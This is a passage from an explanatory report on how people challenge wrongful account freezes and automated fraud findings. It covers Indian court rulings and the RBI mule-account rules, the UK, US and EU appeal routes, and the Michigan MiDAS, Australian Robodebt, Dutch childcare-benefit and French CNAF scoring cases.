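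Tracing that far is hard to justify because each account's share of the stolen money can become very small. Suppose a victim loses ₹100,000, and every account that receives part of it passes it on to three others. Layer 9 then contains 6,561 accounts, each of which has received about ₹15 of the victim's money. Under the "haircut" rule each would owe ₹15, while under the "poison" rule each would be tainted in full. Real trails must often be narrower, given how large the Kochi firm's share was. But Kushwaha reports that entire accounts used to be routinely frozen over disputed sums as small as ₹10.

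CourtKutchehry's *Nationwide freeze after Faridabad cyber fraud* (2025) reports that an investigation in Faridabad, near Delhi, led to the freezing of more than 36,000 accounts across India, some over as little as ₹826. The police themselves asked for a central mechanism to review the freezes. The article doesn't say how many of the account holders were mules, so the total doesn't show how many freezes were mistakes. Gupta's *The Power to Freeze Money, and the Governance to Wield It* (2026) cites a figure of 3.29 million mule accounts on the government's suspect registry by June 2026, which also doesn't show how many were listed by mistake.

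Gupta also cites a report that Indians lost about ₹225 billion to cybercrime in 2025, which is the best argument for freezing accounts before investigating. Once a mule has withdrawn the money in cash, a court order can't bring it back. This is a reason to place a hold quickly, but not to keep it for months or extend it to money that nobody disputes.

### Who may order a freeze

Several Indian courts have held that the police lack the power to freeze accounts in this way. Section 106 of the applicable code of criminal procedure lets a police officer seize suspicious property and report the seizure to a magistrate afterwards. Section 107 covers the proceeds of crime and requires the officer to apply to a magistrate, who normally gives the people affected 14 days to respond but can act without notice if a warning would defeat the purpose.

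The Kerala High Court reasoned that seizure mainly secures evidence, whereas attachment stops someone from disposing of the proceeds of crime. It held that freezing a bank balance is meant to stop such disposal, so it needs a magistrate's order. The Supreme Court declined to hear a challenge to that ruling, and the Bombay High Court followed it.

The Delhi High Court's *Malabar Gold and Diamond Limited v. Union of India* (2026) applied the same reasoning to a company in Cleo's position on a larger scale. Malabar sold a customer about ₹142 million of gold bars and coins between August 2024 and March 2025. It said it had checked the customer's identity and bank details. Other people then accused the customer of fraud, and by 28 March 2025 banks had put about ₹8 million of Malabar's money on hold on police instructions. A status report to the court put the disputed sum at about ₹13.7 million.

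No one had filed a complaint against Malabar. The court asked the authorities whether the company was involved in the offence, and they produced nothing further. On 16 January 2026, more than ten months after the first hold, the court ruled that a customer's alleged crime was not by itself a lawful basis for withholding the seller's money. It called blanket freezes on people who are neither accused nor suspected "manifestly arbitrary". According to SCC Online's summary, the judge ordered the release of the accounts but left investigators free to act if they found specific evidence against the company.

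The same judge ruled similarly for an individual customer of HDFC Bank. Punjab Kesari's *Freezing bank account without FIR is arbitrary, illegal* reports that the man faced no accusation, no registered police case and no court order, and that the judge told the bank to unfreeze his account immediately. In May 2026, the Calcutta High Court also held that a complaint on the cybercrime portal could not justify a freeze without a court order, according to Live Law's *Mere Complaint Through MHA Cybercrime Portal Cannot Justify Freezing Of Bank Accounts* (2026).

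### Holding only the disputed sum

Other rulings are less strict about who may order a hold and focus on how much money it covers. Upadhyay (2026), in *Allahabad High Court Directs Banks To Follow MHA SOP For Frozen Accounts*, describes the case of Ritesh Yadav, a construction businessman. Police in Karnataka had linked ₹36,000 in one of his accounts to a fraud. The freeze spread to his accounts at other banks, and he couldn't pay his suppliers. The court held that the police may require a hold on a specific sum under section 106 but can't tell a bank to block an entire account, and that a notice that names no amount is illegal.

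The Kerala High Court's *Ansar V vs Union Of India* (2026) concerned a 24-year-old whose bank froze his account although the police had asked it to hold only ₹1,400. In October 2026, a judge in Calcutta ordered Axis Bank to unfreeze a businessman's account in a dispute over about ₹2,000 (Das, 2026, *Cannot Freeze Entire Account Over ₹2K Disputed Transaction*).

In a case about a liquor shop near Calcutta, a bank had to defend blocking far more money than was in dispute. The Calcutta High Court's interim order in *Tejhati Fl On Shop vs The Central Bank Of India & Ors* (2026) records that the account held about ₹5 million and that the dispute concerned about ₹89,000, less than 2% of it. Police in Bengaluru said the money had come from the victim's own account. The victim's complaint named four fraudsters' accounts, but not the shop's.

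The bank argued that it had no choice because the shop faced a threat of penal consequences, and that the shop should have sued elsewhere because the police case was in Bengaluru. Mukherjee (2026) rejected both arguments in the 2 November decision in *Tejhati Fl On Shop vs The Central Bank Of India & Ors*. At most ₹89,415 in the account was in dispute, whatever the police had threatened, and the shop and the branch were both within the court's area.

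| Court, 2026 | Disputed sum | What the bank or banks had blocked | What the court released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delhi, January | About ₹13.7 million | About ₹8 million by March 2025, in several accounts | Everything |
| Kerala, March | ₹1,400 | Whole account | All but ₹1,400 |
| Allahabad, August | ₹36,000 | Accounts at several banks | All but ₹36,000 |
| Calcutta, November | ₹89,415 | Whole account | All but ₹89,415 |

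The Delhi ruling is the only one of the four that also returned the disputed money to the seller. A liquor shop that loses the ₹89,415 has lost both the bottles and the payment for them, although it did nothing wrong. The law generally lets a seller who took money in good faith keep it, but the other three orders left whether the seller could do so to the police inquiry or the complaint procedure. The Calcutta order also required the shop to pay in the difference if its balance had fallen below the disputed sum.

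Holding only the disputed sum is still a large improvement over freezing the whole account. Under the earlier rule, a bank should act only if the chance that the suspicion is right exceeds C ÷ (B + C), where B is the harm prevented and C is the harm to an innocent customer. If freezing an entire account prevents 50 units of harm and causes 50, the bank should be more than 50% sure before doing so. Holding one payment might prevent only 25 units, because the mule can still receive the next victim's money, but it might cause only 2, so the required chance falls to about 7%. A flag that is right 15% of the time, as in the earlier illustration, would justify holding the payment but not freezing the account.

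The rulings are weak evidence of how many freezes are wrong, because the cases that reach court are neither a random sample of freezes nor a complete list of the mistakes. The Allahabad judges described their court as "flooded" with petitions over freezes, but hardly anyone would hire a lawyer over ₹1,400, and a real mule has good reason not to sue.

### The complaint procedure since January 2026

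On 2 January 2026 the Home Ministry issued a procedure meant to work without people having to go to court. It limits a hold to the disputed sum where possible and treats a freeze on the whole account as an exception.

An account holder complains to the bank, which checks the customer and, where appropriate, passes the complaint through the national platform within seven days. The investigating officer considers it first, a district officer can review the result, and the holder can appeal to a state officer. According to Kushwaha, a complaint moves up automatically if the first officer hasn't responded within 15 days. If the fraud involved less than ₹50,000, banks must lift the hold after 90 days unless a court has ordered otherwise, and the victim may get a refund without a court order.

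The Kerala judge sent the 24-year-old to this procedure to recover his ₹1,400, and for a sum that small it is the only remedy that makes financial sense. But the procedure is an administrative instruction, not a statute, and Kushwaha says banks have tended to obey police letters that don't comply with it. Customers usually still learn about a hold when a payment fails, and a person in Kerala may have to persuade an officer in Karnataka. Above ₹50,000 there is no time limit, so the hold can last as long as the investigation does.

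People also cannot use the procedure if they do not know about it. The Allahabad court ordered all banks in its area to display the complaint route in their branches and on their websites.

### When the bank acts on its own suspicion

Banks sometimes block an account without a police request because they suspect the holder of being a money mule. A graph model's flag is most likely to matter in these cases.

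Indian courts have disagreed about whether a bank may freeze an account on suspicion. In September 2026 the Calcutta High Court ordered the State Bank of India to unfreeze a businessman's account. It held that the central bank's guidance on monitoring mule accounts did not specifically authorise a freeze on mere suspicion (Das, 2026, *'Money Mule' Suspicion Cannot Justify Account Freeze*). Fox Mandal's *Unilateral freezing of bank accounts held arbitrary and unlawful* describes an Allahabad case in which a dealer in fishery machinery received ₹2.3 million and withdrew ₹500,000. His bank froze the account four days after the payment, without written notice or reasons.

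The Kerala High Court had taken a different view. Its guidelines, as summarised in Chambers' *Financial Crime 2026*, let a bank block withdrawals without warning if it has reason to believe that transactions are suspicious. The bank must tell the customer the reasons on the same day, by text message and registered post. The court argued that only banks can easily spot mules in time. This is a good argument, since the police usually learn of a fraud only after a victim has complained.

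On 4 August 2026, in a case about "digital arrest" scams, India's Supreme Court ordered the Reserve Bank of India to issue, within four weeks, a standard procedure for temporary holds. According to AMLEGALS, the judges also told state governments and police forces to get the existing complaint and refund mechanisms working and to make sure people knew about them.

In September the Reserve Bank published draft rules that gave customers 20 days to respond and allowed a hold of up to 60 days, according to Free Press Journal's *RBI Proposes 60-Day Debit Freeze On Suspected Fraud Accounts*. The draft never came into force. On 27 November 2026 the Reserve Bank replaced it with final rules that shorten most of the deadlines.

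| | September draft | Final rules |
|---|---|---|
| Ground for a hold | A monitoring system flags a transaction of ₹1,000 or more | A high degree of suspicion, with approval from a more senior level |
| Customer's time to explain | 20 days | 7 days |
| Bank's time to decide | 10 days | 7 days |
| End of the hold without an official order | After 60 days at most | 31st day after the report to the police, if the bank is satisfied with its own checks |
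| Start date | 1 April 2027 | 1 July 2027 |

The final rules take effect on July 1, 2027, though a bank may adopt them early. They cover six categories of banks, from large commercial banks to urban co-operatives, according to EconoTimes' *RBI Sets July 1, 2027, Effective Date for Money-Mule Hold Directions* (2026). Until the rules apply, a customer whose bank acts on its own suspicion has to rely on conflicting court rulings. The Calcutta ruling may carry much less weight after July 2027, because it rested on the lack of a specific authorisation, which the new rules provide.

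webindia123's *RBI issues new norms for payment banks to tackle money mule accounts* (2026) reports that a bank must notify customers of a hold promptly, by the end of the next working day if it can't reach them digitally. The notice must give the reasons for the hold, how to get it lifted and the contact details of a responsible officer. Banks must also avoid the "mechanical application" of holds to whole accounts and resolve complaints within 30 days.

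Business Standard's *RBI allows banks to place debit holds on highly suspicious transactions* (2026) quotes the definition of a mule account as covering accounts that someone uses for another person "knowingly or unknowingly" to receive or pass on the proceeds of fraud. An account can therefore be a mule account even if its holder is innocent. That makes sense for stopping the money, but a "mule account" label in a bank's records doesn't establish what the holder knew, and a model trained on such labels will not learn to distinguish innocent holders from complicit ones.

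The draft also said more than the final rules about how banks should find suspicious payments. One sign was a link to known fraud networks, according to Free Press Journal's *Bank Account Flagged Over Cyber Fraud, Will All Your Money Be Frozen?*. The final rules ask for suitable technology and "objective parameters". A network score could meet that description because its formula applies the same weights to everyone, but the score can still be wrong.

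The shorter deadlines help customers who answer but can hurt those who don't, because the bank must report a case to the police if the customer gives no explanation. Suppose a bank places holds on 1,000 accounts and 150 belong to mules, the same 15% as before. If one in five of the 850 innocent customers misses the seven-day window, because they are travelling or have changed their phone number, the bank will report 170 innocent people, more than the number of mules. The share of held accounts that belong to mules should be higher than 15% if banks follow the rule about a high degree of suspicion, but no one has published figures yet.

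A hold that runs its full course would last about six weeks if the bank reports the case promptly and is satisfied with its checks. If the bank isn't satisfied, the rule as reported sets no deadline for releasing the money, whereas the draft had a 60-day limit that only an outside authority could extend. Customers like Ben's sister, who can't document that they knew nothing, are most at risk.

Gupta worries most that the rules give the same power to a large bank with a round-the-clock fraud desk and to a small co-operative without one. She contrasts India with Singapore, where the police, a public authority, make the first decision by issuing the orders that restrict an account. But Singapore's law is meant to stop victims from sending their own money to fraudsters, so the contrast doesn't prove that India's choice is wrong.

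### Britain: notice, an ombudsman and a fraud marker

In Britain, a bank that closes an account has to give at least 90 days' notice and a specific reason under rules that took effect in April 2026. The previous minimum was two months' notice, with no reason required. The new rules apply only to contracts made since they took effect, so many existing customers don't benefit yet.

These rules also give the least help to people with a fraud flag. A bank can close an account faster if it suspects serious crime, and it doesn't have to give a reason if doing so would be unlawful, for instance because of the tipping-off ban. If Cleo's bank closed her account because of Ben's payment, it would probably rely on these exceptions. A customer whose account was merely unprofitable would get the full 90 days' notice.

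A British bank that suspects it is handling criminal money can freeze the account while it asks the National Crime Agency for permission to go ahead with a payment. The agency has seven working days to refuse. If it refuses, the bank must wait another 31 days, and a court can extend that by up to 186 days. The customer may hear nothing during this time. Since 2024, a bank has been able to keep back the suspected sum and release the rest, which is close to the Indian courts' solution.

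Customers can complain to the bank and then, for free, to the Financial Ombudsman Service. If the customer accepts the ombudsman's decision, the bank has to comply with it. The ombudsman can look at evidence in confidence and give the customer only a summary, so an outsider can test the bank's suspicion without revealing to the customer that the bank has reported them to the authorities. But the customer can't correct a mistake in a document they haven't seen.

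Disputes about Cifas fraud markers follow the same route, and the bank has to justify the marker. TSB justified its marker in the case of Mr O, who complained 29 months after the bank recorded it. Evidence such as messages with a buyer is easy to lose in that time. A customer who discovers a marker should therefore ask the bank for its evidence at once, before finding a lawyer or preparing a full complaint.

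### The United States: a lawsuit without the reasons

US banks have no general duty to explain why they closed an account. In the opinion article *Banks should be required to explain the reason for an account closure*, Pratt (2026) writes that regulators let each bank decide whether to give a reason, provided that it doesn't reveal a suspicious activity report.

Kyle Horn, who owns a precious-metals business in San Diego, alleges that Bank of America suddenly closed his account with about $50,000 in it. Eighteen months later he was still trying to get the money back, according to *Frozen or stolen?* (Place, 2026). He is suing for the money and for better protection for other customers. It isn't publicly known whether a graph model or any other automated system was involved.

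Such a lawsuit is difficult for the customer even if the bank made a mistake. If the bank filed a suspicious activity report, the bank can't produce it in court, and federal law protects banks from liability for filing one. The customer can still argue that the bank broke its contract by keeping the balance. This argument is narrower than the one Malabar made in Delhi, where the authorities had to say what they had against the company and could not.

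### Suspended accounts on online platforms

If Cleo advertised her scooter on an online marketplace, her account there could be suspended too. In the EU, the Digital Services Act would then give her more rights against the marketplace than she has against her bank.

The platform must give the account holder a statement of reasons, including the facts it relied on and whether it used automated tools. The account holder has at least six months to complain to the platform, which can't rely on software alone to decide the complaint. They can also take the dispute to an independent certified body, which should normally decide within 90 days, or up to 180 in complex cases. Its decision doesn't bind the platform. Small companies are exempt from the complaint rules.

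These rights apply to restrictions that a platform imposes because a user's content is illegal or breaks its terms. If a marketplace suspended Cleo only because she shared a device with a suspected fraudster, it might argue that the Act doesn't cover her case. Most terms of service forbid fraud, so the argument wouldn't always succeed.

A platform suspension can also damage her case with her bank. The bank is waiting for the advertisement and her messages with Ben, which may exist only in the suspended account. Under India's new rules, she would have seven days to produce them. Complaining to the marketplace would take too long, so she would do better to ask for a copy of her data. It would have been better still to save the messages when she sold the scooter.

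### How the routes compare

| Route | Time to an answer | What the holder learns | Who has to show what | Money meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India, complaint about a police hold | 15 days before it moves up a level; no overall limit for large sums | Often only that a payment failed | Holder documents the payment | All but the disputed sum, if the bank follows the procedure |
| India, High Court | Two months for the liquor shop, more than ten for Malabar | What the police tell the court | In Delhi, the authorities had to show involvement | Blocked until the court rules |
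| India, bank's own hold, from July 2027 | 7 days after the explanation, then up to 30 for the police | Reasons and a contact | Bank needs strong suspicion; holder must explain | Depends on whether the hold covers a sum or the account |
| UK, ombudsman | At least five months for Mr O | Reasons, unless an exception applies | Bank must justify a fraud marker | No automatic access |
| US, lawsuit | More than 18 months for Horn | What the bank chooses to say | Customer must prove a breach | No automatic access |
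| EU, platform complaint | Normally 90 days at a dispute body | Facts and use of automation | Platform must give reasons | Suspension continues |

A successful challenge doesn't always bring compensation. The orders for Malabar, the liquor shop and the 24-year-old in Kerala released money but awarded nothing for the time the account holders went without it, though Malabar had told the court that it couldn't use the funds to pay salaries. The British ombudsman can order a bank to pay for losses and distress, which gives the bank a reason to check a flag before it acts. An Indian bank probably risks less by wrongly blocking ₹5 million over a dispute about ₹89,415 than by ignoring a letter from the police.

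## How a benefit or tax decision is challenged

Unlike a bank, which can block an account on suspicion, a benefit or tax office that wants money back usually has to issue a formal decision. The person can appeal that decision, and the office has to defend it with facts.

### The usual route

Suppose a benefit office has merged Eva's record with that of another person with the same name, and concludes that Eva hid €8,000 of income. Her challenge would normally go through four steps, whose names and deadlines differ between countries.

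| Step | What happens | Who has to show what |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The office tells Eva what it has decided and how long she has to object | The office states the income and where the figure came from |
| Internal review | Another official looks at the case again | Eva says the income isn't hers, and the office checks |
| Tribunal or court | An independent judge decides | The office shows that she was overpaid and, for a fraud penalty, that she meant to deceive |
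| Repayment | The office returns what it took | Eva proves any further loss, such as interest on a loan |

The burden of proof also depends on the type of decision. People who apply for a benefit usually have to show that they qualify, and in many countries a taxpayer has to show that an assessment is wrong. If the tax office decides that Finn under-reported his twenty rents, he will probably have to produce the leases. If it also wants to fine him for deliberate evasion, it normally has to prove that he knew he was under-reporting.

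An office can shift this burden without changing the law by treating a failure to reply as proof. The British tax authority did this when it ended child benefit for parents who hadn't answered its letter. Three well-documented failures, none involving a graph model, show the damage that can follow when a flag becomes a decision.

### Michigan: fraud findings without staff

In 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency began using a system called MiDAS. Until August 2015, the agency let MiDAS issue fraud findings as well as flags, in many cases without staff involvement.

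In the most common error, the agency spread a worker's quarterly wages evenly over the weeks of the quarter. Suppose a cook earns $6,000 in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter, loses her job and claims benefit for the other seven. Averaging gives her wages of about $460 a week, so she seems to have worked while claiming, and the computer treats her truthful report of no income for those seven weeks as a lie. According to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), such averaging caused 72% of the findings that staff had overturned by then in one large group of cases.

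Government Technology reports that Michigan charged penalties of four times the disputed sum, the highest in the country, and took money from people's wages and tax refunds. Some of the first evidence of a fault came from appeals in which judges pointed to problems with the data.

Sander Levin, a member of the US Congress, then asked for an inquiry. The Associated Press (2017) reported that the state reviewed 22,427 automated findings and 93% were wrong. It also reported that in January 2017 a federal judge approved an agreement that stopped the state from collecting money until staff had checked each case and sent the claimant a new notice. The agency finished a wider review that August, two years after it had stopped issuing automated findings. *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned*, from the Michigan business association SBAM, gives the results.

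| Who made the finding | Cases reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| All | 62,784 | 70% |

The 85% is probably a better estimate than the earlier 93% because it covers more cases. Findings that an investigator had looked at were wrong about half as often, but this doesn't cleanly test human review, because the computer may have sent investigators a different kind of case. Even so, a 44% error rate is very poor for a process that involves a person. A reversal doesn't always mean that the claimant owed nothing, because someone can be overpaid by mistake without committing fraud.

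The state refunded $20.8 million, or about $470 per reversed case. That is little compared with the penalties, presumably because many people had not yet paid much. The refunds also didn't cover other harm caused by the accusations. Claimants sought damages for that harm in a 2015 class action, which the state agreed in 2022 to settle for $20 million.

### Australia: Robodebt

Australia made the same mistake with averages on a much larger scale. From July 2015 to November 2019, its human services department took people's income figures from the tax office, spread them evenly over a period and compared the result with the income those people had reported each fortnight. If the two differed, the person had to explain why. If the person gave no explanation, or one that didn't satisfy the department, the department recorded a debt.

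This reversed the burden of proof. Benefit rates depended on what a person actually earned in each fortnight, so the department needed that figure before it could establish a debt, but it asked the recipient to supply it. Someone who had thrown away old payslips, or whose employer had closed, could end up with a debt because they couldn't disprove an average.

The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) puts the unlawful debts at A$1.763 billion or more, claimed from about 433,000 people. The government collected around A$751 million from 381,000 of them. In late 2014, government lawyers had expressed concern that averaging might not comply with the law. Once the scheme was running, a tribunal rejected averaging in many cases, but the department kept using it on everyone else.

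Some of the 433,000 did owe money. The settlement has a separate category for people whose debt, when the department recalculated it properly, was at least as large as the sum it had taken from them. The total therefore covers people whose debts had no lawful basis when the government claimed them, and fewer than 433,000 owed nothing.

The scheme ended the same month that recipients filed a class action. The first settlement, in 2021, paid about A$112 million. A public inquiry then released thousands of documents that the claimants' lawyers had never seen, and two class members used them to try to reopen the case. On 23 June 2026 the court approved a second settlement of up to A$548.5 million, including A$475 million in compensation.

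| Claimant's situation | Fixed payment | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The government took more than the person owed | A$1,750 | None |
| The government took nothing, or no more than the person owed | A$1,000 | Proof of loss or harm |

Claimants can refuse the fixed payment and ask for an individual assessment, with up to A$50,000 available for a psychiatric illness. For the first time, people who became mentally ill after the death of someone close to them can also claim, if a false debt contributed to the death. The court expects the administrators to make the fixed payments by February 2027 and the individual ones by July 2028, thirteen years after the scheme began.

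### The Netherlands: a risk score and a harsh rule

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax administration, which paid the benefit, used a learned model to choose applications for checking. The model scored each application from that application's own data, not from a network, and one of the inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality.

The score explains why some parents faced a check more often than others, but not why a check could ruin them. Officials often reclaimed the whole benefit over a small fault, such as a missing signature or an unpaid part of the parent's own contribution, and the debt could run to tens of thousands of euros. Until 2019 the highest administrative court accepted this all-or-nothing approach, so parents who appealed usually lost. Lawyers, journalists and members of parliament kept pursuing the matter. A parliamentary inquiry condemned the treatment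 of parents in December 2020, and the government resigned the next month. (SyRI, the system that a court in The Hague ruled against in 2020, was a separate one.)

About 69,500 parents applied for compensation before the deadline at the end of 2023, according to the Dutch government. By the end of 2025 the recovery office had assessed nearly all of them. The government told the Dutch senate in a written answer (Eerste Kamer, 2026) that recognised victims had received about €40,400 on average and more than €1.7 billion in total. Dividing the total by the average suggests roughly 42,000 recognised victims, or six in ten applicants.

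About 60% of those victims got exactly €30,000, the minimum. A flat sum is quick to pay and doesn't require people to prove their losses, but it overpays some of them. The senators had asked how often that happened, and the answer included no number. Parents with larger losses can claim additional damages. The Dutch government told parliament that between April and June 2026 another 286 did so after the closing date. Officials weigh the interests involved before refusing a late claim.

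### Why appeals are a poor measure of error

An agency may estimate how often it is wrong from its reversal rate, the share of appealed decisions that a tribunal overturns. This rate is easy to calculate but can be badly misleading. Suppose two offices each accuse 10,000 people of fraud, and the tribunal overturns four in five of the wrong decisions that reach it and none of the right ones.

| | Office A | Office B |
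|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 3,000 | 300 |
| Wrongly accused people who appeal | 150 | 150 |
| Rightly accused people who appeal | 50 | 50 |
| Decisions overturned | 120 | 120 |
| Reversal rate | 60% | 60% |
| Overturned, as a share of all decisions | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| True error rate | 30% | 3% |

Office A makes ten times as many mistakes as Office B, but their appeal statistics are identical. Only one in 20 people wrongly accused by Office A appeals, perhaps because its letters are confusing, compared with half of those wrongly accused by Office B. The 60% reversal rate overstates the error rate in both offices, since people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. The share of all decisions overturned, which an agency would probably prefer to quote, understates it because it counts every unappealed decision as correct.

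Michigan provides an unusually direct test of that assumption. WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017) confirms that the wider review covered people who had received a fraud penalty and had not appealed. None of these 62,784 cases would have appeared in appeal statistics, and about 44,000 of them were wrong. Many people in Australia also took no action, even when there was money to collect. Garbutt-Young's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* reports that about 125,000 people registered for the second settlement, compared with 433,000 whom the government had pursued. Some of the rest may have had no valid claim, or thought A$1,000 wasn't worth the trouble.

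A low reversal rate can also mean that the judges share the agency's mistake. Dutch parents lost their appeals for years because the courts accepted the rule that was harming them. A high reversal rate does little good if the agency treats each defeat as an isolated case, as Australia's agency did.

A better method would be for independent reviewers to re-examine a random sample of decisions, including ones nobody appealed. In a sample of 400 decisions from each office, they should find about 120 wrong ones in Office A (30%) and 12 in Office B (3%). Chance could move the estimate for Office A to between about 25% and 35%, but it would still be precise enough to tell the two offices apart.

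### France: a case that has outlived its algorithm

Most of the people in these cases were challenging decisions about their own money. In France, campaigners are challenging the score itself.

The family benefits agency, CNAF, pays about 13.8 million households a month. CNAF says its score estimates the risk of an overpayment and helps local offices choose whom to check. Other checks are random or follow from contradictions in the data. The score therefore doesn't predict fraud. A household whose income changes every month has more to report and more chances to make a mistake, so inspectors using an accurate model would probably check many poor and honest people.

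According to minutes of the agency's ethics committee (CNAF, 2025), one reason for looking only for overpayments is that 90% of underpayments are corrected over time, but only 40% of overpayments are. This makes financial sense for the agency, but it means that inspections mostly look for errors in the claimant's favour.

In October 2024, 15 organisations led by La Quadrature du Net, a French digital rights association, challenged the algorithm before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. They argue that it discriminates and that it breaks the GDPR's limits on automated decisions. Ten more organisations joined in January 2026. According to La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026), the agency acknowledged discriminatory effects in an internal study it carried out in 2025, and the coalition has given the study to the court. The study is stronger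 evidence than the flag rates available in most such disputes because the agency produced it, but this description of it comes from the agency's opponents.

At a November 2025 meeting, the agency's ethics working group warned of a high risk of litigation over such models in Europe, according to notes also published by CNAF. The group said the Council of Europe's position implied either choosing people at random or justifying the targeting very rigorously. It also treated how much freedom staff have in using the score as a central question. That question would be central in court too, because under the SCHUFA ruling a score that staff draw on strongly can itself count as an automated decision.

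CNAF switched to a new model in January 2026 and published its source code on 15 January. In a filing the next month, La Quadrature du Net pointed out that the old model, from 2018, was in use when the agency made the contested decision, and said the agency hadn't yet answered a request for it. The court could therefore rule on a model that is no longer in use, though its view of the legal questions would still matter for the new one.

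The written phase was due to end in January 2026, and the applicants expected a public hearing that spring, according to La Quadrature du Net. There is no public sign of a judgment yet. The applicants have also asked the court to refer the case to the CJEU, which would delay the outcome but could settle the matter for the whole EU.

### When the disputed fact is about somebody else

French inspectors also collect evidence that a claimant can hardly answer. In November 2026, La Quadrature du Net (2026) announced a separate case against the rules under which police and benefit offices exchange information. It quotes a former inspector who said that colleagues note the number plates of cars parked outside a claimant's home and ask the police who owns them, to check whether the claimant, usually a woman, really lives alone. This check involves no score, but a graph system would use the same kind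 of link between a claimant and a car owner.

The cook in Michigan could refute her average by producing seven weeks of missing payslips. A woman accused of living with a man has to show where he lives, and the best evidence is his lease and electricity bill. He doesn't have to give her these, and may not want to if they have separated. Because the office can ask him directly or look up his tax address, it should have to prove the relationship. Some couples who do hide a shared home would escape by coordinating their answers, but this is a smaller drawback than that of Australia's approach, which made people liable for any discrepancy they couldn't explain.

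An appeal should dispute the alleged fact rather than the score. A tribunal can decide whether a man lived at an address on certain dates, but recalculating a score can't settle that, so a claimant should first ask what link the score was based on.

A mistake in a graph may also need to be corrected for people other than the one who complained. In Michigan and Australia, the same faulty formula was used for everyone, so an agency could find the other victims by listing the cases that used averaging. With a network score, each wrong record can affect a different set of people. If the office clears Ben, Cleo's score in the payments-only example falls from 0.35 to 0.07, and any decision that relied on the higher score needs to be reviewed. If every account has 30 contacts and the model uses two rounds, clearing one person can change the scores of up to 900 others.

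The office can find those 900 only if it has kept a copy of the graph as it was on the day of each decision. Denmark's benefit authority has said that it continually overwrote its lists of high-risk cases. An office that overwrites its links in the same way could correct Ben's record and still keep reclaiming money from people it had suspected because of him.
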